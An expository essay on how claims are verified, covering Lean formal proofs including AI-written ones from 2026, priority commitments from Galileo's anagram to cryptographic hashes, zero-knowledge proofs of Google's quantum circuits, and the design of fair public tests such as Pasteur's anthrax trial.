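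The proof starts by writing the even numbers m and n as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Then m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number. That would be enough on paper, but in Lean the author must also justify the step from 2a + 2b to 2(a + b), usually by naming an earlier theorem or calling a program that finds one. Lean turns the completed proof into a *proof object*, a complete record of which rule justifies each step.

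Finally, a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step in the proof object follows from the rules, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. The kernel doesn't use any information about where the proof came from, so it doesn't matter whether a careless student or an unreliable language model wrote it, even after thousands of failed attempts. Readers need to trust only the kernel, which is far smaller than the programs that help people write proofs.

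Writing down every step makes formal proofs very long. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). In August 2026 the company's model Claude wrote a formal version in 11 days. The formal version has 13 million lines and proves 29,500 intermediate theorems.

### The Kepler conjecture

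Formal proof gained much of its reputation from a case in which human referees gave up checking a proof. In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler proposed that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with the help of his student Samuel Ferguson, with 250 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

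The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, appointed twelve referees. After four years their head, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy". The journal published the mathematical argument in 2005 without the certification it had hoped for.

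Most scientific papers deserve less than a 99% probability of being correct, but the remaining doubt bothered Hales because no human could realistically finish checking the work. He had already started a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof, and in 2010 he and five colleagues published corrections to errors in the original proof. The formal proof was completed in August 2014, and Hales and 21 colleagues described it in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017). Checking one part of it, a large collection of inequalities, took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

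The theorem that the computer checked is short. Place balls of radius 1 anywhere in space, with their centres at least 2 apart so that they don't overlap. Then there is a constant c such that, for every distance r of at least 1, the number of centres within r of a fixed point is at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

A reader can work out in a few minutes that this is what Kepler meant. A ball of radius r has r³ times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so dividing the formula by r³ gives the largest fraction of space that the balls can fill. That fraction is π/√18, or about 0.7405, plus a term c/r that shrinks to zero as r grows.

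A reader who skipped those few minutes could miss a serious error. If someone had typed 3 instead of 2 for the smallest distance between centres, the theorem would still be true, because balls that are further apart fill less space, but it would be much easier to prove and would leave Kepler's question open. The computer would still have accepted a proof of it.

### What people still have to judge

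The referees of the Kepler proof faced years of work, while a reader of the formal version has a few lines to check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* makes the same comparison for the ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. A reader can confirm that the formal theorems match the papers by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

Someone still has to read a machine-checked file to confirm that it states the right theorem. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI's October release (13%) did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted one of these files should have given it about an 87% chance of proving the paper's theorem. A mismatch doesn't make the paper wrong, but it means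 that Lean checked a different claim. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), written shortly after the release, Gasarch worried less about bugs in Lean than about people coding a theorem incorrectly and so verifying a different one.

How much someone has to read depends on the definitions behind the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so its formal statement is easy to follow. A theorem about curved spaces relies on layers of definitions, and an error in any of them can change what the theorem means. An assumption that nothing satisfies is especially dangerous, because it makes the theorem trivially true whatever its conclusion.

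A reader should also find out which *axioms* a proof uses. An axiom is a statement assumed without proof. Lean has three standard ones, all of which mathematicians generally accept. One lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. Authors can add their own axioms, and one that contradicts the others would let them prove anything. Lean also has a placeholder called "sorry", which marks a gap that the author means to fill later. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem and show whether it depends on such a gap. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its proof uses only the three standard axioms and contains no placeholders.

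The kernel can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a bug, since corrected, that had made Lean show a bogus proof as checked. The usual protection is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people, because those checkers are unlikely to have the same bug.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, put these concerns into four questions in November 2026. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them:

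1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Eight days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he made with Claude, was about 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions within about a day. The statement came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had vetted it before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

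It mattered that Alpöge had to prove a statement other people had written for their own purposes, because when a claimant writes both the statement and the proof, an error in the statement may be what makes the proof possible. Torres notes that on the same day another mathematician posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written in the ordinary way, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. Alpöge's version was vastly longer and harder to understand, but the community could certify it in a day. Explaining *why* the hypothesis is true, which a kernel doesn't check, was much less successful.

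### Lean proofs from AI companies in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing Lean proofs with their most important mathematical results. In three of these releases, the Lean proofs covered different amounts of what the papers claimed.

The first refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem in which a computer gets a list of conditions, each about three on-off switches, and has to decide whether some setting of the switches meets them all. With n switches there are 2^n possible settings. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) credits the hypothesis to Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed it in 1999. It states that there is a fixed number c above 0 such that every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps. To refute it, a method must make the exponent a smaller and smaller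 fraction of n as n grows.

OpenAI's paper and its Lean proof both do this, but with different exponents:

| | Exponent, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper | n × log log n ÷ √(log n) |
| OpenAI's Lean proof | n × (log log n)² ÷ √(log n) |

Each expression shrinks towards zero when divided by n, since √(log n) eventually outgrows any power of log log n. The Lean proof therefore shows that the hypothesis is false, but not that the method is as fast as the paper says. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read the formal statement the day after the announcement and found it correct for this weaker bound. He also calculated that OpenAI's method tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The refutation made no practical difference to solving 3-SAT, although it overturned an assumption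 behind hundreds of theoretical results.

Anthropic released its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, with a Lean proof of its main theorem. According to the company's description, quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed version. Anthropic acknowledged that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says", and kept the Lean statement short so that readers could check the match themselves.

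A second copy of a model is a weaker reviewer than an independent one because it may misread a definition in the same way as the first. Suppose a model misstates one theorem in ten. An independent reviewer who catches 80% of these errors would leave 2% of the theorems misstated. A copy that shares half of the misreadings and catches 80% of the other errors would leave 6% misstated. This weakness affects only the comparison between the statement and the paper, since the kernel checks the proof.

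Both Lean proofs also counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave running times for something closer to an ordinary computer. Experts would normally take the connection for granted. Less than two weeks earlier, Fortnow had explained why such connections are hard to formalise in *Complexity and Lean* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. A proof he had previously explained there relied on a certain combination of quick calculations being quick itself. He hadn't mentioned this because it was so obvious, but proving it in Lean would be very complicated. Novaknown reports that an independent volunteer, Carlos Toledo, published checks on 6 November that connected the two machines for both companies' proofs, although some of the connecting steps were still in prose.

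Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had also each posted more traditional evidence, a simpler proof that experts could follow. Such proofs help guard against errors the kernel can't catch, such as a mistyped definition, because a mathematician who understands why a faster method exists is unlikely to have been misled by one.

The second release, on 23 November, settled Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Quanta describes the example that both companies' proofs used, the *permanent* of a square table of numbers, which is a sum of products of the table's entries. The *determinant* is the same sum with some of the plus signs changed to minus. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, and the proofs establish that no similarly quick method exists for permanents.

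*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. The paper's title, "VP ≠ VNP over every field", shows why a reader has to look closely at the formal statement. A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and in the smallest one 1 + 1 = 0. Plus and minus are then the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. A theorem about the permanent alone therefore can't cover every field, and a reader should check which polynomial the formal statement uses when 1 + 1 = 0.

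The third release had the largest gap between the papers and the Lean proof. On 4 December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any smooth four-dimensional space with the overall shape of a sphere can be smoothly transformed into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. A counterexample is called an exotic sphere. OpenAI's six papers describe several ways to construct exotic spheres and conclude that there are infinitely many. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the Lean theorem establishes that at least one exists. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the Lean proof doesn't cover the infinite family or the papers' other results.

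OpenAI adapted the formal statement from one in Mathlib, which is a good source. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) found that the statement matched the standard conjecture. The auditors also searched all 327,902 lines of code and found no placeholders or added axioms. Such a text search takes little time and would have exposed the crudest ways to cheat.

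The Lean proof also takes a different route from the lead paper. That paper relies on "lasagna modules", which the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to invent. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted, but pointed out that the lasagna-module argument had no Lean proof yet, joking "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison immediately set up a public project to write one.

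The joke rests on the disclosure argument. Once the leading companies attach Lean proofs to their best results, readers start to wonder about results that come without one. But formalisation is still much harder in some areas than others, so a missing Lean proof is weaker evidence of a problem than a battery company's missing test records. OpenAI's October release included a proof, without a Lean version, that random choices give no extra power to programs with very little memory. Fortnow drafted his post on the difficulty of formalising such results partly to explain why the Lean version was missing, but OpenAI released it before he could publish the post.

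## Proving priority or possession without revealing the result

Rivals can often use the same evidence that readers need to check a claim. An astronomer who describes a newly discovered moon precisely enough for others to find it may lose the chance to study it first, and a researcher who publishes a flaw in a bank's software shows thieves how to get in. If they withhold the details, their audience has only their word. One solution is a *commitment*, a record that fixes a claim at a given date so that the claimant cannot alter it later, whether or not anyone else can read it yet.

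### Anagrams and sealed notes

In July 1610 Galileo noticed that Saturn seemed to have a smaller star on each side. He wanted credit for the discovery but also time to keep watching. According to Italian Journal's *Men Who “See” Stars*, he told the Tuscan court in plain words on 30 July, and sent the astronomer Johannes Kepler and others only a scrambled sentence:

smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras

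Kepler rearranged the letters into a clumsy line of Latin, "Salve umbistineum geminatum Martia proles", which hails twin children of Mars. He took it to mean that Mars had two moons. In November Galileo gave the real solution, "Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi", which means "I have observed the most distant planet to have a triple form".

Kepler's sentence uses exactly the same 37 letters as Galileo's, if u and v count as one letter, as they did in Latin. The anagram was therefore an equally good record of either discovery. Mars does have two moons, which astronomers first saw in 1877. If someone had found them in 1611, Galileo could have produced Kepler's sentence and claimed them too. His plain letter to the Tuscan court was much better evidence of what he had meant.

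Like any commitment, the anagram could establish when Galileo made his claim, but not whether it was correct. The two "stars" were actually the ends of Saturn's ring, which his telescope was too weak to show clearly.

Robert Hooke, the English experimenter, used an anagram for his law that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. MacTutor's *Robert Hooke* dates his discovery of an instance of the law to 1660 and his public announcement to 1678. In the mid-1670s, he printed the letters of "ut tensio, sic vis" ("as the extension, so the force") in alphabetical order, as "ceiiinosssttuu", so their arrangement gave no clue to the phrase.

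*Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics*, an article from the British Society for the History of Mathematics, explains that Hooke was in a dispute with the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens and had come to distrust the Royal Society's register of discoveries. He printed four anagrams at the end of a book, later revealed two of them, and left the others scrambled.

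People at the time knew that an anagram could have more than one solution. In 1668 the mathematician John Wallis called for an international standard, so that nobody could give a cipher a meaning its author had not intended. Huygens had suggested rules, including a limit of sixty letters, which helps because a longer string can usually form more sentences.

Huygens also used ciphers to prove to a rival that he had a solution. In 1690 the German mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz invited others to find the curve of a hanging chain. Huygens sent him an answer written mostly as the first letters of words, which he expected Leibniz to read easily if Leibniz had solved the problem too. Leibniz read it at once and replied that one sign in the equation differed from his own. Huygens asked several times for a cipher in return and, as far as BSHM's account goes, never got one. He argued that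 rivals should always exchange ciphers first, because someone who sends a full solution may later suspect that the other person copied it.

The Paris Academy of Sciences has offered a more secure method since 1735. An author signs and seals a note, the Academy stores it, and the author can later ask for it to be opened. Researchers had deposited more than 18,000 notes by 2012, according to Pour la Science (2013). A sealed note has only one reading, and the Academy, which has no stake in the claim, vouches for the date.

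In February 1940 Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, deposited a sealed note on the random movement of particles with the French Academy of Sciences. He died a few months later. The Academy opened the note in 2000, and mathematicians recognised him as a pioneer of the subject. Because the note had stayed sealed at the Academy, nobody could have suspected his family of adding later discoveries to it.

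Depositors have to trust the Academy not to look at what they deposit. Biagioli (2012), in *From ciphers to confidentiality*, argues that every method of establishing priority carries some similar risk, because journal editors, referees and patent clerks see claims before the public does and could steal or leak them.

### How a hash hides a claim and binds its author

Claimants today can commit to a file without giving it to anyone by publishing a *cryptographic hash* of it, a short string that a computer calculates from the file's contents. One common method, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. When the claimant releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches the one published earlier.

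A good hash hides the file's contents because nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash, but people can still guess the contents and check. If a drug company publishes a hash of either "the trial succeeded" or "the trial failed", an outsider can hash both sentences and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the sentence before hashing it and keeping the number secret until it reveals the result.

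A good hash also *binds* the author, because nobody can find a second file that produces the same string. For SHA-256, the obvious way to find two matching files, hashing one after another until two agree, would take about 2^128 attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second. Anagrams are less binding, and Kepler found a second reading of Galileo's with pen and paper.

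A claimant who publishes a hash of a file has to keep the file exactly as it was. When Jacob Bernoulli published a coded answer about the shape of bent beams in 1691, one letter was missing and two were wrong, but readers could still make sense of it once he released the key. If a single letter of a hashed file changes, the hash no longer matches, and readers can't tell whether the claimant made a small mistake or substituted a different file.

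A hash also contains no date, so it establishes priority only if someone other than the claimant can confirm when it appeared, for instance because a newspaper printed it. Huygens took a similar precaution in 1691, when he sent a copy of his cipher to a friend the day after he sent it to Leibniz. An alternative to hashing is to encrypt a file and release the key later, as First Proof, a set of research problems for AI models, did with its answers.

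### Committing to many claims and revealing one

Suppose ten drug trials are about to report results, and each will either succeed or fail, so there are 1,024 possible combinations. A fraudster writes a prediction for each combination and posts the 1,024 hashes in scattered places, so one of his predictions must be right. After the results come out, he reveals that prediction and never mentions the others. The hash matches and the date is genuine, but the prediction is no evidence that he knew anything.

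A smaller number of commitments can do almost as much damage. The table below assumes that an expert always predicts correctly, while a guesser has a 1% chance of being right each time and shows only a success:

| Commitments the guesser makes | Chance that at least one is right | Likelihood ratio of a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 50 | 39% | 2.5 |
| 200 | 87% | 1.2 |

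The Academy's sealed notes allowed something similar. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed, but the assistant still reported seeing the rays. Pour la Science found that Blondlot had deposited a sealed note before four of his fourteen published reports on N-rays, and that other researchers had deposited notes too. None of them ever asked the Academy to open one.

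Nothing suggests that these researchers were dishonest, but they took no risk by depositing sealed notes. If N-rays had been real, a note could have helped its author win a priority dispute, but since the rays didn't exist, the notes stayed sealed. The Académie des sciences also lets authors withdraw a note unopened, although it records the withdrawal in a register.

The remedy is a public list of every commitment a claimant makes, including those never revealed. Readers can then treat any commitment left unrevealed without explanation as a probable failure. The fraudster would have to list all 1,024 predictions, so a correct one would not impress readers. The list works only if readers know that the claimant has no other lists, perhaps under another name. Public registers of study plans, which researchers file before they collect data, depend on the same condition.

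### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software. If it published a flaw immediately, attackers could exploit it before the software's maintainers fixed it. If it only announced that it had found thousands, outsiders could not check the claim. Anthropic therefore publishes a ledger with one entry for each finding. At first, an entry shows only a date and a hash of the finding's details. Once Anthropic has told the maintainers, the entry also shows how serious the flaw is. When the time allowed for a fix runs out, it also names the software and the type of flaw.

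On 2 November 2026 the company gave these figures:

| | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Entries in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list with a mark beside it, so the company can't quietly drop a finding that turns out to be wrong. But the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and its models found about five times as many possible flaws, so outsiders can't use the ledger to calculate how often Claude raises a false alarm. This matters less than it would for predictions, because a flaw that lets attackers into a program is real however many false alarms came before it.

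The date beside each hash doesn't prove priority by itself. Anthropic says the date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash or first listed it. If another researcher publishes a flaw on 20 October and Anthropic later reveals the same flaw in an entry dated 15 October, the hash proves Anthropic was first only if someone outside the company saved a copy of the ledger containing that hash before 20 October.

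A hash also doesn't show whether the report is correct. To find out whether the flaws were real, Anthropic hired six security firms, which tried to reproduce each finding they received and judged how serious it was. They confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they examined. Anthropic's definition of a valid finding is fairly generous, since it includes flaws that others had already reported and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

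That percentage may not apply to everything Anthropic reported. Of the 5,087 reports, 1,862 had gone through the outside firms. The other 3,225 went directly to maintainers, sometimes at their request, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. At the error rate of the findings the firms checked, about 190 of them would be false, but there is no particular reason to expect the same rate.

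Patches are better evidence than the verdicts of Anthropic's firms, because maintainers who write and release a fix spend their own time on it and gain nothing by flattering Anthropic. The company also considers patches more reliable, though slow. By its count, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws it reported. More than 4,000 reports had no known fix, which could mean that the flaws are minor or that maintainers can't keep up.

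### Proving that a secret works

Readers of the ledger can't judge a flaw for themselves until Anthropic reveals it. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a claimant can convince readers that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret.

Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they are different colours. Ben holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls. He shows them again, and Anna tells him whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, Anna could only guess, and would get all 20 answers right about once in a million attempts. If she does get them all right, Ben can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

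*zk-X509* (2026), a paper on digital identity, gives the three properties such a proof must have: an honest claimant can convince the audience, a dishonest one can't, and the audience learns only that the statement is true. In practice, the second property allows a tiny chance of error, like Anna's one in a million.

Ben can't convince anyone else, because he and Anna might have agreed on the swaps in advance. To convince the public, a claimant needs test questions that nobody could have chosen to suit the answers. Cryptographers often calculate the questions by hashing the secret itself, so a cheat who alters the secret to suit the questions gets new questions.

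### Google's withheld circuit

On 31 March, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that their team at Google had greatly reduced the resources a future quantum computer would need to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and many other systems. The attack is a *circuit*, a list of operations for the computer to carry out on its *qubits*, the quantum version of bits. Its running time depends mainly on the number of *Toffoli gates*, a particularly resource-intensive operation.

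Google's researchers released a zero-knowledge proof and withheld the circuit. They had published earlier work of this kind in full, but now feared that doing so would help attackers. They also thought that publishing an estimate without proof might do harm, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence and an unsupported claim that someone can break it may start a panic. Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, compared their decision to that of two physicists who in 1940 calculated how much uranium a chain reaction needed and kept the answer to themselves.

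*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) describes what Google proved. The team wrote a public program that reads a secret circuit, calculates its hash, generates 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's contents, and simulates the circuit on each one. It also counts the qubits and gates. The zero-knowledge proof shows that this program ran on a circuit with the published hash and accepted it. Google did this for two circuits, one using at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates and the other using more qubits but fewer gates.

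The circuits perform *point addition*, a calculation that the attack repeats many times. They don't have to be right every time, because a circuit that fails on 1% of inputs makes the whole attack fail at most 1% of the time. If a circuit failed on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be less than

0.99^9024 ≈ 2^−130

That is far stricter than an ordinary experiment would need, since 459 tests would reduce the chance to 1%. But someone cheating in private could make a trivial change to a faulty circuit, get 459 new inputs, and repeat this until a version passed, which would take about a hundred attempts. With 9,024 tests, no realistic number of attempts would be enough.

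The proof doesn't cover the rest of the attack. To get its cost, Babbush and colleagues added 196,608 gates to each point addition for looking up values in a table, and multiplied by the 28 additions that the attack needs:

(2,700,000 + 196,608) × 28 ≈ 81 million

This is within the 90 million gates they announced, and experts can check it without seeing the circuit because the method is standard. Their estimate that a suitable machine could find a key in about nine minutes is less certain because it depends on assumptions about hardware, including error rates and control system speed. Nobody has built a quantum computer nearly large enough to test it.

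### A forged proof

Two weeks after the announcement, a security company published a proof of a circuit that seemed to be far better than Google's. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the figures:

| | Google's low-qubit circuit | Google's low-gate circuit | Trail of Bits' forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,700,000 | 2,100,000 | 0 |
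| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |

Trail of Bits forged a proof by exploiting bugs in Google's checking program, without making any advance in quantum computing. The bugs let it submit a circuit that broke the rules and get a false resource count. Google's original verification code accepted the forged proof.

The cryptography had worked, since the program had run and accepted the circuit. A Lean proof of the wrong theorem has the same kind of fault, because the computer checks the proof correctly but people misjudge what it proves. Any expert would have been suspicious of a count of zero Toffoli gates, but a dishonest claimant could have chosen a more believable number.

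Bugs of this kind also make an accepted proof weaker evidence than the 2^−130 suggests. If one false claimant in a hundred could find and exploit a bug in the checking program, an accepted proof would have a likelihood ratio of at most about 100, however many inputs the program tested. Having more people examine the program would raise that limit.

Google corrected the program, and Babbush and colleagues released a revised version on 15 April. Trail of Bits reported that Google's scientific claims were unaffected. It also said it had found the bugs only because Google had published the program with good documentation. In its view, zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and cryptographers rather than in scientific experts.

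In the revision, Google switched to hashing the circuit files directly, which changed the published hashes. Babbush and colleagues state that the circuits are identical and that the old hashes still work with the old version of the program. This is very likely true, but outsiders can't confirm it while the files are secret. A claimant who has to replace a commitment should expect some suspicion, and can reduce it by leaving the old one in place, as Google did.

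### How long the secret lasted

Google's circuits stayed ahead of public research for about two months. André Schrottenloher, of the French research institute Inria, then published a full design and the code to build it in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). His circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. They passed tests on 10,000 random inputs, and anyone can download them and repeat the tests.

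Schrottenloher's work is strong evidence that circuits that need as few resources as Google's exist, and it doesn't depend on the checking program that Trail of Bits exploited. But it can't show that Google had such a circuit in March. Readers still need the zero-knowledge proof to establish that, or the original files to compare with the published hashes.

Craig Gidney, one of Google's researchers, congratulated Schrottenloher and admitted that Google's team had not expected the secret to last the year. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that four months before the announcement, the team had published a paper on a different problem that described a new way to save space when multiplying. Multiplication is also the part of point addition that uses the most resources, and Schrottenloher saw that the method was relevant there.

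Gidney now thinks zero-knowledge proofs are a poor way to publish this kind of research and that "we should just publish openly." Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals also learn from the announcement whom to threaten.

*ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to build circuits that do the same calculation with fewer resources. In July, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) reduced the number of qubits to 835, but used about 24 times as many gates as Google's low-qubit version. In September, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, reported circuits from the competition that were below the limits Google had proved for its low-gate version. They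 did not claim a strict improvement, because the two teams count resources differently and offer different evidence that their circuits are correct.

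## Setting a test that a false claim would fail

Google wrote the program that tested its own secret circuits, and Trail of Bits found a way to make that program accept a false claim. Most claimants design the demonstrations that others use to judge them, and they can often make a test easy to pass without misreporting anything.

### Five choices

Suppose a dowser says she can sense water flowing underground. A test of her ability involves five choices, and any of them could let her pass without the ability if she made it herself:

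| Choice | How she could pass anyway | A better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the task | She offers to find water in a valley where almost any well would strike it | A sceptic buries ten pipes and runs water through one of them |
| Who holds the answers | A friend who knows the right pipe walks beside her and slows down near it | Nobody near her knows which pipe is running |
| Who runs the apparatus | Her brother works the valves and coughs at the right moment | A plumber she has never met works them out of sight |
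| How many attempts count | She repeats the test until she succeeds | Both sides fix the number in advance |
| Whether failures are published | She tells the newspapers only about her good days | The organiser publishes every result |

Suppose dice choose one of ten pipes in each round, and a dowser passes the test by naming the right pipe three times in a row. Someone who is guessing passes one test in 1,000. A dowser who is right 90% of the time passes 73% of tests, so she is about 730 times as likely to pass as a guesser. This is the likelihood ratio of a pass.

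A dowser who fails a test may blame the weather or the plastic pipes. The tester can prevent some of these excuses by first telling her which pipe is carrying water, letting her walk the course, and asking her to confirm that she can feel the water. If she can't, the test is unsuitable, and both sides learn this before the real trial.

### Boyle's witnesses

In 1659 Robert Hooke built an air pump for the natural philosopher Robert Boyle, who used it to draw air out of a large glass globe and study what happened to objects inside. In one experiment Boyle put in a barometer, a glass tube in which a column of mercury stood about 29 inches high. As the pump removed the air, the mercury fell most of the way down, which Boyle took as evidence that air pressure had been holding it up.

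Few people could check this, because air pumps were expensive and only a handful existed in Europe. Boyle therefore repeated the experiment in front of the mathematicians John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren, and named them in the book he published in 1660. *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (Shapin and Schaffer, 1985) describes how he also tried to make witnesses of his readers. He gave far more detail than an argument needed, added careful engravings of the pump, and reported experiments that had failed. For example, he had expected two smooth marble discs that were stuck together to separate once the air was gone. He reported that they stayed together, and blamed a leak.

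Wallis, Ward and Wren could vouch that the mercury fell when someone worked the pump, but not that the globe was empty, since they could not have seen a leak or a substance finer than air. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes attacked Boyle on this point, arguing that the pump leaked and that the globe was always full of some kind of air. He could argue this without denying what the witnesses had seen. More witnesses would not have helped Boyle answer him, since they would all have been looking at the same pump.

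A second pump led to a new dispute. In 1661 Christiaan Huygens, using his own pump in The Hague, found that a column of water stayed up after he had removed the air, provided he had first cleared the water of bubbles. Boyle suspected that Huygens's pump leaked, while Huygens thought his own was the better one. People watching the two pumps could have given truthful reports that seemed to contradict each other. The English accepted the effect only after Huygens came to London in 1663 and helped to produce it there. Shapin and Schaffer also found that nobody in the 1660s built a working pump from Boyle's description without having seen one. Even a very detailed report may leave out something its writers do without thinking.

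### Pasteur's sheep

Louis Pasteur gave his critics more control. In early 1881 he announced that he had a vaccine against anthrax, a disease that was killing many French sheep and cattle. Hippolyte Rossignol, a veterinarian who doubted Pasteur's theories, persuaded the agricultural society of Melun to sponsor a public trial and offered his farm at Pouilly-le-Fort. Pasteur signed a programme that set out what he would do and predicted that the vaccinated sheep would survive and all the unvaccinated ones would die.

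Pasteur's team vaccinated half the sheep on 5 May and again on 17 May. On 31 May they injected both halves with live anthrax bacteria. According to René Vallery-Radot, Pasteur's son-in-law and biographer, the veterinarians present asked for a triple dose, shook the tube in case the dangerous part had settled to the bottom, and had the team inject vaccinated and unvaccinated animals alternately. These precautions made it hard to give the vaccinated sheep a weaker injection. A crowd came back on 2 June to see the result:

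| | Vaccinated | Dead by that evening | Unvaccinated | Dead by that evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Goats | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cattle | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The unvaccinated cattle survived, but they developed fever and large swellings, while the vaccinated ones stayed well. One vaccinated ewe died soon afterwards, and the veterinarians who examined her attributed her death to that of the lamb she was carrying.

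If the vaccine had done nothing and 24 of the 48 sheep had died at random, the chance that the dead would be exactly the 24 unvaccinated sheep would be about one in 32 trillion. Counting the ewe as a failure raises the chance only to about one in a trillion. The main remaining doubts are about how the trial was conducted, such as whether someone chose the healthier sheep for vaccination, but it is hard to see how that could have produced such a complete result.

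The audience nevertheless misunderstood how the Pouilly-le-Fort vaccine had been made. Pasteur had told the Academy of Sciences that he weakened anthrax bacteria by growing them in warm broth exposed to air, and he attributed the weakening to oxygen. People assumed that he had made this vaccine the same way. His family kept his laboratory notebooks private for decades. When the historian Gerald Geison studied them for *The Private Science of Louis Pasteur* (1995), he found that the team had used a vaccine that Pasteur's assistant Charles Chamberland made by treating the bacteria with potassium dichromate, an antiseptic. This method was closer to that of a rival, the Toulouse veterinarian Henry Toussaint, who had reported protecting sheep in 1880 with material treated by heat or carbolic acid.

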